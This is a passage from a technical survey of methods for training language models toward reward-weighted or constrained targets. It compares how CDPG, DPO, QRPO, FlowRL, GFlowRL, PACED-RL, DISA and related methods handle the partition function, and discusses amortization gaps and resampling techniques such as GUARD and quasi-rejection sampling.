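CDPG estimates Z_c from the outputs it samples in each round, and the estimate is poor when few of them satisfy the constraint. Other training methods learn log Z_c with a network, use a reward for which its value is known in advance, or compare outputs in pairs so that it cancels. Most of them are much less sensitive to an inaccurate value than CDPG, because they minimize the reverse KL.

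### Why the direction of the KL matters

In the forward KL, the target probabilities P_c(x)/Z_c weight the outputs, so 1/Z_c multiplies the whole gradient. If an estimate of log Z_c is off by 1, that prompt is weighted too heavily or too lightly by a factor of 2.7. In the reverse KL, the target appears only inside a logarithm, so dividing by Z_c adds the constant log Z_c to the loss and doesn't change the gradient. KL-penalized reinforcement learning can therefore ignore Z_c.

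Including log Z_c can still make reverse KL training less noisy. With samples from the policy, the gradient is the average of [log(π(x|c)/P_c(x)) + log Z_c]·∇log π(x|c), where P_c(x) is now the score for a graded reward, a(x|c)·exp(r(x,c)/β). Replacing log Z_c with any other constant gives the same average, because ∇log π averages to zero under π. With log Z_c, though, the bracketed term is zero for every output once the policy matches its target. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that β log Z_c is the average penalized reward of the optimal policy, which makes it a natural baseline late in training.

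This freedom disappears when the samples come from somewhere else. Generating text is slow, so many teams prefer to train on outputs from an older policy, a stronger model or a fixed dataset. They start by rearranging the definition of the graded target:

r(x,c) = β log( p_c(x)/a(x|c) ) + β log Z_c.

This equation holds for every output, so one can replace p_c with π and minimize the squared difference between the two sides on outputs from any source. But the constant now matters, because too high a value lowers the probability of every output in the dataset and too low a value raises them all.

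### Cancelling it with pairs

Two outputs for the same prompt share the same Z_c. Writing the equation for a better output x⁺ and a worse one x⁻ and subtracting gives

r(x⁺,c) − r(x⁻,c) = β [ log( π(x⁺|c)/a(x⁺|c) ) − log( π(x⁻|c)/a(x⁻|c) ) ].

D denotes the right-hand side. REBEL (Gao et al., 2024) minimizes the squared difference between the reward gap and D. DPO (Rafailov et al., 2023) does not need numerical rewards. It assumes that people prefer x⁺ to x⁻ with probability σ(r(x⁺,c) − r(x⁻,c)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It substitutes D for the reward gap and minimizes −log σ(D) over the recorded preferences.

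Subtraction removes Z_c, but it also removes any information about how probable the two outputs should be in absolute terms. For the sentence about the sisters, with β = 0.5, the graded target raises the probability of "Les 2 sœurs sont parties" (pass) from 0.06 to 0.27 and lowers that of "Les deux sœurs sont parties" (fail) from 0.90 to 0.55. A policy that lowers the first to 0.03 and the second to 0.06 has the same D, so its REBEL loss on this pair is zero, although 91% of its probability has gone to other outputs.

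Matrenok and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on pairs lowered the probability of both outputs and shifted it toward text outside the dataset. They also note that both outputs in a pair may be better than what the model currently writes. Both should then become more likely, but training on the comparison can make one of them less likely. DPO also ignores how much better the preferred output is. A program that passes all its tests gets the same label whether the other program passes 90% of them or none.

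### Making it a known number

Z_c(β) is the average of exp(r(x,c)/β) over the base model's outputs, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. Estimating it from samples is impractical if a few rare outputs have very high rewards, because the exponential makes them dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.1 and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate would take more than 10^40 samples per prompt.

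Their method, QRPO, changes the reward so that its distribution is always the same. It replaces r(x,c) with a quantile u(x,c), the share of the base model's outputs for that prompt whose reward is no higher. An output that beats or ties 80% of them gets 0.8. If ties are rare, a tenth of the base model's outputs have a quantile below 0.1, half have one below 0.5, and so on, which means that u is uniform between 0 and 1. The partition function is then an easy integral:

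Z = ∫ e^(u/β) du from 0 to 1 = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

It is the same for every prompt. At β = 0.1 it is about 2,200. The loss is

[ u(x,c) − β log Z − β log( π(x|c)/a(x|c) ) ]²,

and it works on single outputs from any source. Since the log ratio starts at zero, the first update raises an output's probability only if its quantile exceeds β log Z, which is 0.77 at β = 0.1. Under the final target, the best output is 10 times as probable as before and the median one about 15 times less probable.

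The quantile still needs estimating, by scoring a few base-model outputs for each prompt and counting how many score no higher than the training output. This estimate is far less noisy than an estimate of Z_c because a quantile cannot exceed 1. Matrenok and colleagues used 1 to 20 such outputs.

QRPO does not suit a yes/no constraint, because almost every comparison is a tie. Every pass has a quantile of 1, and every failure has a quantile equal to the base model's failure rate. The formula for Z then contains the pass rate again, which has to be estimated from samples, as acknowledged in an appendix to the paper. The target also favors passes only weakly when they are rare. For the sisters, failures have a quantile of 0.9, and at β = 0.1 the target passes only 23% of the time. For the page reference, failures have a quantile of 0.4, and the target passes 99.8% of the time.

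For graded rewards the results are good. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and picked the best by validation score. These are win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark in which a judge model compares answers, adjusted for length. SimPO is a relative of DPO that corrects for length during training:

| Model and training data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
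| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, the starting model scored 20.9%, REBEL 26.1%, DPO 30.2% and QRPO 32.7%. Matrenok and colleagues attribute QRPO's lead to the information lost when rewards are reduced to preferences. That cannot be the whole explanation, because REBEL keeps the size of reward differences and still did worse than DPO.

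Their best chat results also came from very small values of β, such as 0.0003. At that setting the threshold is 0.998, so training lowers the probability of nearly every training output and relies on the model to generalize toward better ones. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge this and report that such runs improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply. An exact Z does not prevent the drift they criticize in pairwise methods if the data contain almost nothing above the threshold.

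### Learning it with a network

A network can also learn to predict log Z_c from the prompt. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, took this idea from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, a family of models that sample objects in proportion to a reward. Their loss for an output x is

w · [ log Z_φ(c) + (1/|x|)·log( π(x|c)/a(x|c) ) − r̂(x,c)/β ]².

Z_φ is a small three-layer network that maps the language model's average internal representation of the prompt to one number. It trains alongside the policy on the same loss. The factor w corrects for samples from a slightly older policy. To compute r̂, the average reward of the eight answers sampled for that prompt is subtracted from the ordinary reward, and the difference is divided by the standard deviation of the eight rewards. The value of 1/β is 15. Without w and the division by |x|, the length in tokens, the gradient for samples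 from the current policy is twice the gradient of the reverse KL.

Zhu and colleagues divide by length because log probabilities add up over thousands of tokens and would otherwise cause very large gradients. Dividing by length also changes the target. If all answers had 1,000 tokens, the minimum of the loss would be the graded target with β a thousand times smaller, which is nearly the yes/no target. If lengths vary, long correct answers gain more than short ones. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and its correct answers are equally likely to have 900 or 1,100 tokens. At the minimum of this loss, the longer ones would gain about 1.6 times as much probability as the shorter ones.

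On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 35.6% with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO. At 32 billion parameters the gap was larger, 48.4% against 38.3%. FlowRL also did best on three programming benchmarks, and a judge model rated its answers to competition problems as nearly twice as diverse as those of the next-best method. It is unclear how much of this comes from the learned constant, because removing only the factor w cut the 7B average to 26.7%, below GRPO.

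### Replacing the network with noise

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested the network by replacing its output at every step with a random number of mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matches the range of values the network produces. The 7B model's average accuracy was 36.19% with the random numbers and 35.61% with the trained network. They conclude that a new network cannot learn anything useful in the few hundred steps such training lasts.

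FlowRL's loss suggests a simpler reason. For a given policy, the value of log Z_φ(c) that minimizes it is roughly the average over sampled answers of

r̂(x,c)/β − (1/|x|)·log( π(x|c)/a(x|c) ).

Subtracting the group average makes r̂ average zero on every prompt. The remaining log ratio per token is small on every prompt, so the network has very little to learn. The noise was also small compared with the reward term, which has a standard deviation of 15. The samples came from a recent copy of the policy, so errors in the constant mostly cancelled.

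At 32B, however, the same replacement lowered the average from 48.39% to 44.73%, which Liu and colleagues mention only in an appendix. Both comparisons appear to rest on single runs, and individual benchmarks moved by up to 8 points at 7B and 10 points at 32B, some up and some down. The experiment is decent evidence that FlowRL's network is not essential at 7B, but it does not settle whether larger models need it.

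Liu and colleagues' stronger complaint is that FlowRL's training is unstable. In its published training log, the gradient norm exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps, while GRPO's stayed below 7. They attribute this to the network that estimates the partition function, but outputs in the range they simulated with noise could not cause such large gradients on their own. Either the network produced rare extreme values or something else contributed.

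GFlowRL drops the network and estimates log Z_c as the average over the sampled group of

r(x,c)/β − log( π_old(x|c)/a(x|c) ),

where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. Each term is the logarithm of the ratio P_c(x)/π_old(x|c) that CDPG uses. CDPG averages the ratios themselves, which gives Z_c on average. The average of their logarithms is too low:

average of log( P_c(x)/π_old(x|c) ) = log Z_c − KL(π_old‖p_c).

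The error disappears only when the policy reaches its target. It would be severe in CDPG, where a policy 5 nats from its target would get weights about 150 times too large. In GFlowRL the estimate is only a baseline, so the error does little harm. The resulting update is close to ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning with the group's average subtracted, and Liu and colleagues compare the estimate to the group average in GRPO.

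These are average accuracies on the six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| FlowRL with noise for log Z | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% | not reported |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% |

Clipping limits how far any single answer can pull the policy. It accounts for 3.9 of the 5.3 points by which GFlowRL beats FlowRL at 7B, so the new estimator accounts for 1.4 at most. Even that figure is uncertain, because the GRPO and FlowRL scores were probably copied from Zhu and colleagues. They match to two decimals on nearly every benchmark, yet the two papers list different numbers of samples per prompt (8 and 16) and different evaluation settings. A variant labelled as using a constant log Z reached only 25.3%, a drop that is hard to explain because it is too large to be noise.

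The better argument for dropping the network is that GFlowRL trained successfully in settings where FlowRL failed to converge. One was a task of writing attacks against other language models, where rewards are rare and noisy. The others were two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. On these models, GFlowRL beat GRPO by 2.5 points at 30 billion parameters and by 1 point at 235 billion.

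### A network that predicts difficulty

A network of the same kind can learn something useful if the loss gives it something to predict. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, made two changes to FlowRL in a method called PACED-RL. They used plain 0/1 rewards in the derivation and measured movement from the latest policy π_old instead of the base model. The value of log Z_φ(c) that best fits the samples then satisfies

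β log Z_φ(c) = V(c) + β KL(π_old‖π),

where V(c) is the pass rate of π_old. The policy moves very little in one step, and Kim and colleagues measured the last term at below 0.004. The network's output, multiplied by β, is therefore a prediction of the pass rate.

The network learns the pass rates, 0.10 for the sisters and 0.60 for the page reference, rather than the target's log partition function, because it fits the average residual of a policy that is still far from its target. With β = 0.05, the true β log Z_c would be 0.88 for the sisters and 0.97 for the page reference. The pass rates are better for choosing prompts, since the true values hardly differ.

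PACED-RL trains on the prompts whose predicted pass rate is closest to 50%, where a batch is most likely to contain both successes and failures. Predicting the pass rate for all 40,000 prompts takes about a tenth of a second, while a training step takes five or six minutes. PACED-RL also replays earlier correct answers, starting with the prompts where the prediction was furthest off.

On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.1% with PACED-RL, 29.1% with GRPO and 27.1% with FlowRL. A 7B model averaged 40.1%, 37.2% and 36.5% respectively. LILO also reached 40.1% on the 7B model, but it generates answers to four times as many prompts and keeps the most informative ones, so PACED-RL needs much less computation. The network's own contribution is less certain, because without replay PACED-RL scored 30.2% on the smaller model, while MoPPS, which has no such network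 and predicts pass rates from each prompt's past results, scored 30.4%.

Kim and colleagues also replaced FlowRL's partition-function network with an estimate computed from the sampled group. This version learned faster than the original and reached higher final performance, which supports Liu and colleagues, but only on normalization. A group estimate can't be used to choose prompts, because it can be computed only after the model has answered them.

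### Using the average reward instead

PACED-RL's network ends up predicting the average reward. The training recipe for Kimi K1.5 and K2, two Chinese language models, skips the network and uses the average reward of the sampled answers directly. It fits the policy to

log( π(x|c)/π_old(x|c) ) = ( r(x,c) − r̄_c )/β,

where r̄_c is the average for the prompt. The exact formula has β log Z_c in place of r̄_c. The two are close when β is large, but as β shrinks β log Z_c rises toward the highest possible reward while r̄_c stays where it is. For the sisters at β = 0.1, they are 0.77 and 0.10.

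With the lower value, the formula asks for the impossible. It would multiply the probability of each passing translation by e^9, or about 8,100, when they already add up to 0.10. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, so training settles on a compromise. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, worked out what it is:

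π(x|c) = π_old(x|c) · exp( Δ/β − W( (λ/β²)·e^(Δ/β) ) ), with Δ = r(x,c) − r̄_c.

W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·e^w, and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. W grows with the reward, so it holds back the best outputs most. The same policy is the exact solution of a different problem, which is to maximize

average reward − β KL(π‖π_old) − (λ/2β) χ²(π‖π_old).

The χ² divergence is the average of (π/π_old − 1)² over samples from π_old, and it penalizes large relative changes much more heavily than the KL does. This penalty is the implicit regularization in the paper's title. For 0/1 rewards and small β, the penalty's coefficient is about V(1 − V)/2, so the penalty remains even when β is almost zero.

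The effect is greatest on hard prompts. At β = 0.1, the exact update would raise the pass rate on the sisters prompt from 10% to 99.96% in one step, while the average-reward version raises it to 75%. On the page-reference prompt, both versions exceed 99.8%. A smaller step is often wise, because the exact target depends on an estimate of Z_c from a handful of samples. Suppose Z_c is estimated from 15 other answers. If they all fail, the exact formula leaves a failing answer's probability unchanged. If one passes, the formula's target is that probability divided by almost 1,500. With the average reward, one pass divides it by about 2.

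Xu and colleagues found the same difference in training. The version that estimated Z_c was very unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β, while the average-reward version trained smoothly. On two years of the AIME mathematics competition, the average-reward version averaged 19.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and 44.0% with a 30B mixture-of-experts model. GRPO averaged 13.8% and 32.2%. GSPO, a more stable variant of GRPO, matched the average-reward version's score on the larger model but reached only 13.8% on the smaller one.

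The target moves because the reference is always the latest policy. Matrenok and colleagues show that N exact rounds with β, each starting from the previous result, produce the same policy as one round with β/N. With yes/no rewards, the target therefore approaches p_c, the filtered base model, as N grows. The average-reward version treats all passing outputs of a prompt alike, so in theory it also keeps their proportions. In practice, errors carry over from one round to the next, as they do in rejection-sampling fine-tuning that samples from the latest model.

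### Estimating it before training

Z_c stays fixed during training, so one can also estimate it beforehand, as Kruszewski and colleagues did with samples from the base model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DISA*, sample instead from a much stronger model, because a weak base model rarely solves hard problems. If q(x|c) is the stronger model's probability for an output, the estimate is the average of

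( a(x|c)/q(x|c) ) · exp( r(x,c)/β )

over eight outputs per prompt. A small network learns to predict the logarithms of these estimates. It then stays frozen while the policy trains on a loss like FlowRL's, so a mistake by the policy cannot disturb the constant.

The main experiments used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the sampling model. On six mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 65.5% with DISA, 64.8% with FlowRL, 62.7% with GSPO and 49.4% with GRPO. DISA's lead over FlowRL was 0.7 points on this model and 0.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B, both too small to mean much. Another table in the paper lists 61.3% for DISA on the 4B model, which would put it behind FlowRL and GSPO. A judge model rated DISA's answers as more varied than FlowRL's, 3.7 against 3.4 on a five-point scale, while the base model scored 3.9.

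Wang and colleagues also repeated the procedure with a 4-billion-parameter sampling model, and the average fell from 65.5% to 37.1%, not far above the untrained model's 29.7%. They attribute this to noisier estimates of Z_c. But noise should have made the estimates harder to predict, and the small network predicted both sets about equally well. A systematic error would explain the drop better. The average weight would be correct with infinitely many samples, but with long texts a typical weight is far too small. If the sampling model's tokens are on average 0.1 nats less probable under the base model, the first factor for a 1,000-token answer is typically around e^(−100). The rare answers that would raise the average to its true value almost never appear among eight samples.

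The collapse is also hard to reconcile with the noise experiment on FlowRL. Random errors that average out over training only add noise to the update, but an error that repeats every time a prompt comes up can keep pushing the update in one direction. It doesn't fully cancel because the samples never come exactly from the current policy and the loss is divided by length. If that is the reason, a frozen estimate needs to be more accurate than one that changes from batch to batch.

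### The methods side by side

| Method | Treatment of Z_c | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPG | Estimates it from each batch | Samples from the policy, some of which pass | Prompts with very low pass rates |
| KL-penalized reinforcement learning | Never uses it | Fresh samples from the policy | Old or outside data; strict yes/no targets |
| DPO, REBEL | Cancels it | Two outputs per prompt, with a preference or rewards | Both outputs can lose probability |
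| QRPO | Knows it exactly | A graded reward and a few scored base-model outputs | Yes/no constraints; very small β |
| FlowRL | Learns it during training | An extra network | Noisy rewards and mixture-of-experts models |
| GFlowRL | Averages log ratios in the group | Several recent samples per prompt | Too low until the policy reaches its target; small groups |
| PACED-RL | Learns a pass rate in its place | An extra network and 0/1 rewards | Does not normalize the target |
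| Average reward | Replaces β log Z_c with r̄_c | Several samples per prompt | Slow on hard prompts; no fixed reference |
| DISA | Estimates it once, then freezes it | A much stronger model to sample from | Weak sampling models; long outputs |

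## How closely one model can follow many targets

All of these methods produce a single policy that only approximates its targets. For a yes/no constraint, rejection sampling follows p_c exactly without training, by sampling from the base model until an output passes. But it must repeat this process for every new output, whereas a policy needs computationally intensive training once and then generates each output in a single sample.

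### When training pays off

Each try passes with probability Z_c, so rejection sampling takes 1/Z_c tries per accepted output on average. Before training, the average pass rate is 0.006 on the digit constraint and 0.4 on the compile constraint. At those rates, an accepted output takes an average of 167 and 2.5 tries, respectively. At 0.006, one accepted output in twenty takes about 500 tries or more.

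A fair comparison has to count the outputs that CDPG samples during training, and also the trained policy's own failures. Suppose users resample whenever the policy fails:

| | Digits in French | Compilable Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tries per accepted output, base model | 167 | 2.5 |
| Pass rate after CDPG | 0.7 | 0.65 |
| Tries per accepted output, policy | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Outputs sampled during training | 1.02 million | 2.05 million |
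| Accepted outputs before training pays off | 6,200 | 2.1 million |

The gradient updates take extra compute, so the true break-even points are later. For the compile constraint, most people would do better to filter the base model's functions, which is simpler and exact.

These figures are based on the average pass rate, which understates how many tries rejection sampling needs. The sentence about the sisters takes 10 tries and the page reference takes 1.7, an average of 5.8, but calculating from their average pass rate of 0.35 gives only 2.9. A few very hard prompts can account for most of the tries. Training is therefore more attractive when pass rates are uneven, provided the policy improves on the hard prompts too.

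Time can matter as much as total compute. *Proof Flow* (2024), a study of fine-tuning for formal proofs, notes that samples that take less compute let a theorem prover explore more strategies within a practical time limit.

### The amortization gap

The accuracy lost by sharing one model across many targets is easiest to measure in variational autoencoders, which generate images from a short list of hidden numbers. Many lists could have produced a given image, and their exact distribution is too complicated to compute. An encoder network therefore takes the image and outputs a simple approximation, such as a separate bell curve for each number. The same encoder is used for every image, much as one policy is used for every prompt.

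Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, split the encoder's error in two. The approximation gap is the error that remains after fitting the best approximation to each image separately. The amortization gap is the additional error from using the shared encoder. They worked with the reverse KL, but the same split applies to CDPG. If π*_c is the best policy that training on prompt c alone could produce, then

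KL(p_c‖π) = KL(p_c‖π*_c) + [ KL(p_c‖π) − KL(p_c‖π*_c) ],

where the bracket is the amortization gap. The crude policy from earlier, which had to use one probability for both prompts, could have matched either prompt perfectly on its own. Its errors of 0.012 and 0.013 nats are therefore entirely amortization gap.

Cremer and colleagues found these gaps on training images, in nats, with bell-curve approximations:

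| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

Sharing one encoder across images caused more error on the harder images, and it caused most of the error on photographs. The proportions may differ for language models. The image generator trains together with the encoder, and Cremer and colleagues show that the generator learns to make the true distributions easier to approximate, which shrinks the approximation gap. In CDPG the targets are fixed, so training can't make them easier for the policy to approximate.

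One could measure the amortization gap in CDPG by copying the finished policy, training the copy on a single prompt and checking how much closer it gets to that prompt's target. Korbak and colleagues report only the total divergence, so the size of their gap is unknown.

### Too few parameters, or conflicting updates

A model with too few parameters can't fit every target, however long it trains. In an extreme case, Cremer and colleagues retrained an encoder with no hidden layers for a fixed image generator. Its amortization gap was 43 nats, compared with an approximation gap of 1.9. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but in a separate test large encoders overfitted and did poorly on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity for this reason.

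A language model's remaining error is not always due to its size. In a capacity test, Go and colleagues trained a GPT-2 fine-tuned on movie reviews to imitate the original GPT-2. Forward KL training lagged even though the policy had enough parameters for a perfect match.

Go and colleagues also found that scores on the positive-sentiment task rose steadily as the model grew to 1.5 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence about capacity, because each target is built on its own base model and therefore changed along with the policy.

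Neither experiment used prompts, so neither could show interference, which occurs when an update for one prompt makes the policy worse on another. Interference can happen even if some setting of the parameters would fit every target. CDPG works only because prompts share parameters, but this sharing also causes interference when what the policy learns from common cases is wrong for unusual ones. CDPG's failure on the "thorny question" sentence may be an example, since the policy had learned to write numbers as digits but left the pronoun "one" alone.

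### New prompts and new kinds of prompts

Korbak and colleagues tested CDPG on prompts that were not used in training but came from the same datasets. The good results rule out simple memorization of the 5,000 training prompts. The tests don't show whether a model that learned to write numbers as digits in parliamentary speeches would also do so in recipes or text messages.

Go and colleagues' capacity test provides limited evidence about transfer to new kinds of prompts. The original GPT-2 can summarize an article followed by "TL;DR:", but the version fine-tuned on movie reviews had lost this ability. Training it back toward the original largely restored its ROUGE scores, although that training used no articles or summaries. Extending a new constraint to new kinds of prompts is probably harder, because here the model only had to recover an ability it had recently lost.

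The closest thing to a direct test comes from work on reasoning. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to write the intermediate steps of arithmetic problems. The target for a problem c is proportional to

a(x|c) · (probability that the base model gives the right answer after writing the steps x).

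This is the graded target with β = 1 and the logarithm of that probability as the reward. They trained the policy with a GFlowNet objective on additions and subtractions of three or four numbers. At test time the policy received only the problem. It could use a calculator that handled two numbers at a time, so it had to break longer problems into steps. These are the shares of new problems that each method solved:

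| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning method | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Distribution matching | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

Distribution matching did best at every length, but it lost almost half its accuracy on five-number problems, the only length it had not trained on. Little of the drop comes from longer problems having more chances for error. If each operation failed independently at the rate implied by the three-number problems, the model would still solve 91% of the five-number problems. The unfamiliar length doesn't explain the whole drop either, because some of it also appears on four-number problems, which were in the training data. Accuracy also measures distance from the target only indirectly.

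In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 900 five-sentence stories to write a missing fourth sentence. On 100 new stories, GPT-4 rated the model's sentences 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 2.4 for prompting. Like Korbak and colleagues' tests, this one used new prompts similar to those in training. Hu and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work.

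### Writing one token at a time

A policy can match a simple target almost perfectly. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-J for a random integer between 0 and 100, its answers were far from uniform, with a divergence of 3.37 nats. Training reduced the divergence to about 0.0001 nats. The task required little planning because the answers were so short.

With longer outputs, the policy has to look ahead because, as the comparison with masking showed, the target weights each token by the base model's chance of passing after it. The policy has to learn these weights for every partial output of every prompt. In their paper on guaranteed generation, Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". The target makes an opening such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less likely because it often leads to the banned word. Grammar-constrained decoding does not look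 ahead and would block only the word itself.

The "amazing" task has the opposite rule, that the output must contain the word. A simple sampler generated text freely from Gemma-2B and forced the word in as the last token if it had not yet appeared. Every output passed, but the forward KL from the target was 6.06 nats, practically the same as the base model's. This is because the sampler never makes the word more likely earlier in the text, where it usually appears under the target.

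Some constraints are easy to follow exactly. If a text must begin with certain words, one can write those words and let the base model continue. Kim and colleagues use logic puzzles to prove that no such shortcut exists for constraints in general. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on true/false variables. Checking a proposed solution is fast, but if the P ≠ NP conjecture is true, no fast method can determine for every puzzle whether a solution exists.

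The proof uses a base model that can write any puzzle followed by any proposed solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. The target then contains every solvable puzzle and no unsolvable one. Suppose an ordinary language model produced exactly the same texts. The probability that it writes a given puzzle would be above zero if the puzzle is solvable and zero otherwise. A language model can compute that probability quickly, so one could quickly check whether any puzzle is solvable, which contradicts the conjecture.

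The argument also holds when the puzzle is in the prompt. A policy that matched p_c for every solvable puzzle would write a correct solution on its first try, and a quick check would confirm it.

The theorem concerns exact matches in the worst case, so it sets no minimum error for ordinary constraints such as digits or compilable code. Training alone still cannot guarantee that every output meets these constraints, because a neural policy always assigns some probability to outputs that fail.

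### Resampling until an output passes

Kim and colleagues' GUARD trains a policy with DPG and then samples from it until an output passes. This removes all failures but leaves the policy's proportions among passing outputs unchanged. Of the two terms in the earlier split of the forward KL, resampling eliminates the failure term, log(1/V), where V is the policy's pass rate, and leaves the term for wrong proportions. It takes 1/V tries per output on average. Since neither term can be negative, a policy within D nats of its target needs at most e^D tries on average, and its accepted outputs are also within D nats. Lowering the forward KL therefore limits both the number of tries and the remaining error. The half-trained policy for the sisters' sentence needs two tries on average, and its accepted translations are 0.31 nats from the target.

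Kim and colleagues tested GUARD on their "amazing" and story-ending tasks, where the trained policies needed 2.4 and 3.3 tries per accepted text, respectively. In the "amazing" task, the accepted texts were 0.63 nats from the target, about a tenth of the forced sampler's distance. By the same count as before, the samples saved match the 800,000 used for training after about 1,850 texts.

Asking for the word in the prompt and discarding failures also guarantees that every remaining text passes, without any training. But the texts then resemble each other much more. Kim and colleagues measured how often samples shared five-word sequences, with lower scores meaning more variety. Exact samples from the target scored 0.032, GUARD scored 0.040, and prompting scored 0.156.

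The story experiment used only five openings, so it is weak evidence of how GUARD would work across many prompts. Resampling is a risk on prompts where the policy almost never passes. CDPG's average pass rate of 0.7 on digits could mean that 70% of sentences always pass and 30% never do, in which case the sampler would run forever on that 30%. A practical system needs a limit on tries and something to return when it reaches that limit.

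### Trading more tries for a closer match

Quasi-rejection sampling also corrects the proportions among passing outputs. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, introduced it for any target whose scores P_c(x) one can compute. It samples an output x from the policy and accepts it with probability

min( 1, P_c(x) / (B·π(x|c)) ),

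where B is a positive number that the user chooses. Failing outputs have a score of zero, so the sampler always rejects them. Among the passing ones, it rejects those that the policy writes too often relative to the others. The accepted outputs follow a distribution proportional to min(P_c(x), B·π(x|c)), and no step requires Z_c.

For the half-trained policy, the ratio P_c(x)/π(x|c) is 0.13 for "Les 2 sœurs sont parties" and 0.8 for "Les 2 sœurs s'en sont allées". Different values of B give:

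| B | Tries per accepted output | Share of the rarer translation | Total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 14% | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 25% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 40% | 0 |

At low values of B, the sampler accepts every passing output, as GUARD does. Once B reaches the largest ratio, the result is exact. Exact sampling here takes eight tries, compared with ten for filtering the base model, so the half-trained policy helps little.

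A policy that rarely produces one of the target's outputs can even increase the number of tries that exact sampling needs. The earlier policy that always passes but produces the rarer translation once in a thousand tries has a largest ratio of 40, and exact sampling from it takes 400 tries per output. A policy that will supply samples for this method therefore has to cover the target as well as pass often, and training with the forward KL encourages this coverage.

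For a neural policy, the largest ratio is usually unknown and may not be finite, so users have to use an approximation. Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the approximation and the target is at most the target probability of outputs whose ratio exceeds B. Users can also estimate this distance from samples to decide how much accuracy is worth the extra computation.

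They tested the method on GPT-2 biographies, with a target of only scientists, half of them women:

| Sampler | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Policy trained with DPG | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| Quasi-rejection, keeping 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Quasi-rejection, keeping 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first tenfold increase in compute. The next hundredfold increase adds less than five percentage points to the share of women.

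Kim and colleagues compared the method with simple resampling on the "amazing" task, using a deliberately poor policy. Halving the divergence took 1.36 times as many samples, and reducing it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. Independent Metropolis–Hastings, a standard method that repeatedly proposes a replacement for the current sample, needed 10 and 50 times as many. The comparison measured divergence only in where the word appeared in the text, which understates the full divergence.

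Eikema and colleagues also tested the sampler on three prompts, each a sentence to paraphrase. The target was GPT-2 restricted to texts that another model scored as close in meaning to the original. The candidates came from translating the sentence into German and back, not from a trained policy. Even when the sampler kept only one candidate in 100,000, the total variation distance from the target was near zero for one sentence, 0.20 for another and 0.42 for the third. The translation model chose each token from its 30 most likely options, so it could not generate some of the target's texts, whatever the value of B. A single acceptance rate can therefore give nearly exact samples for one prompt and poor ones for another.
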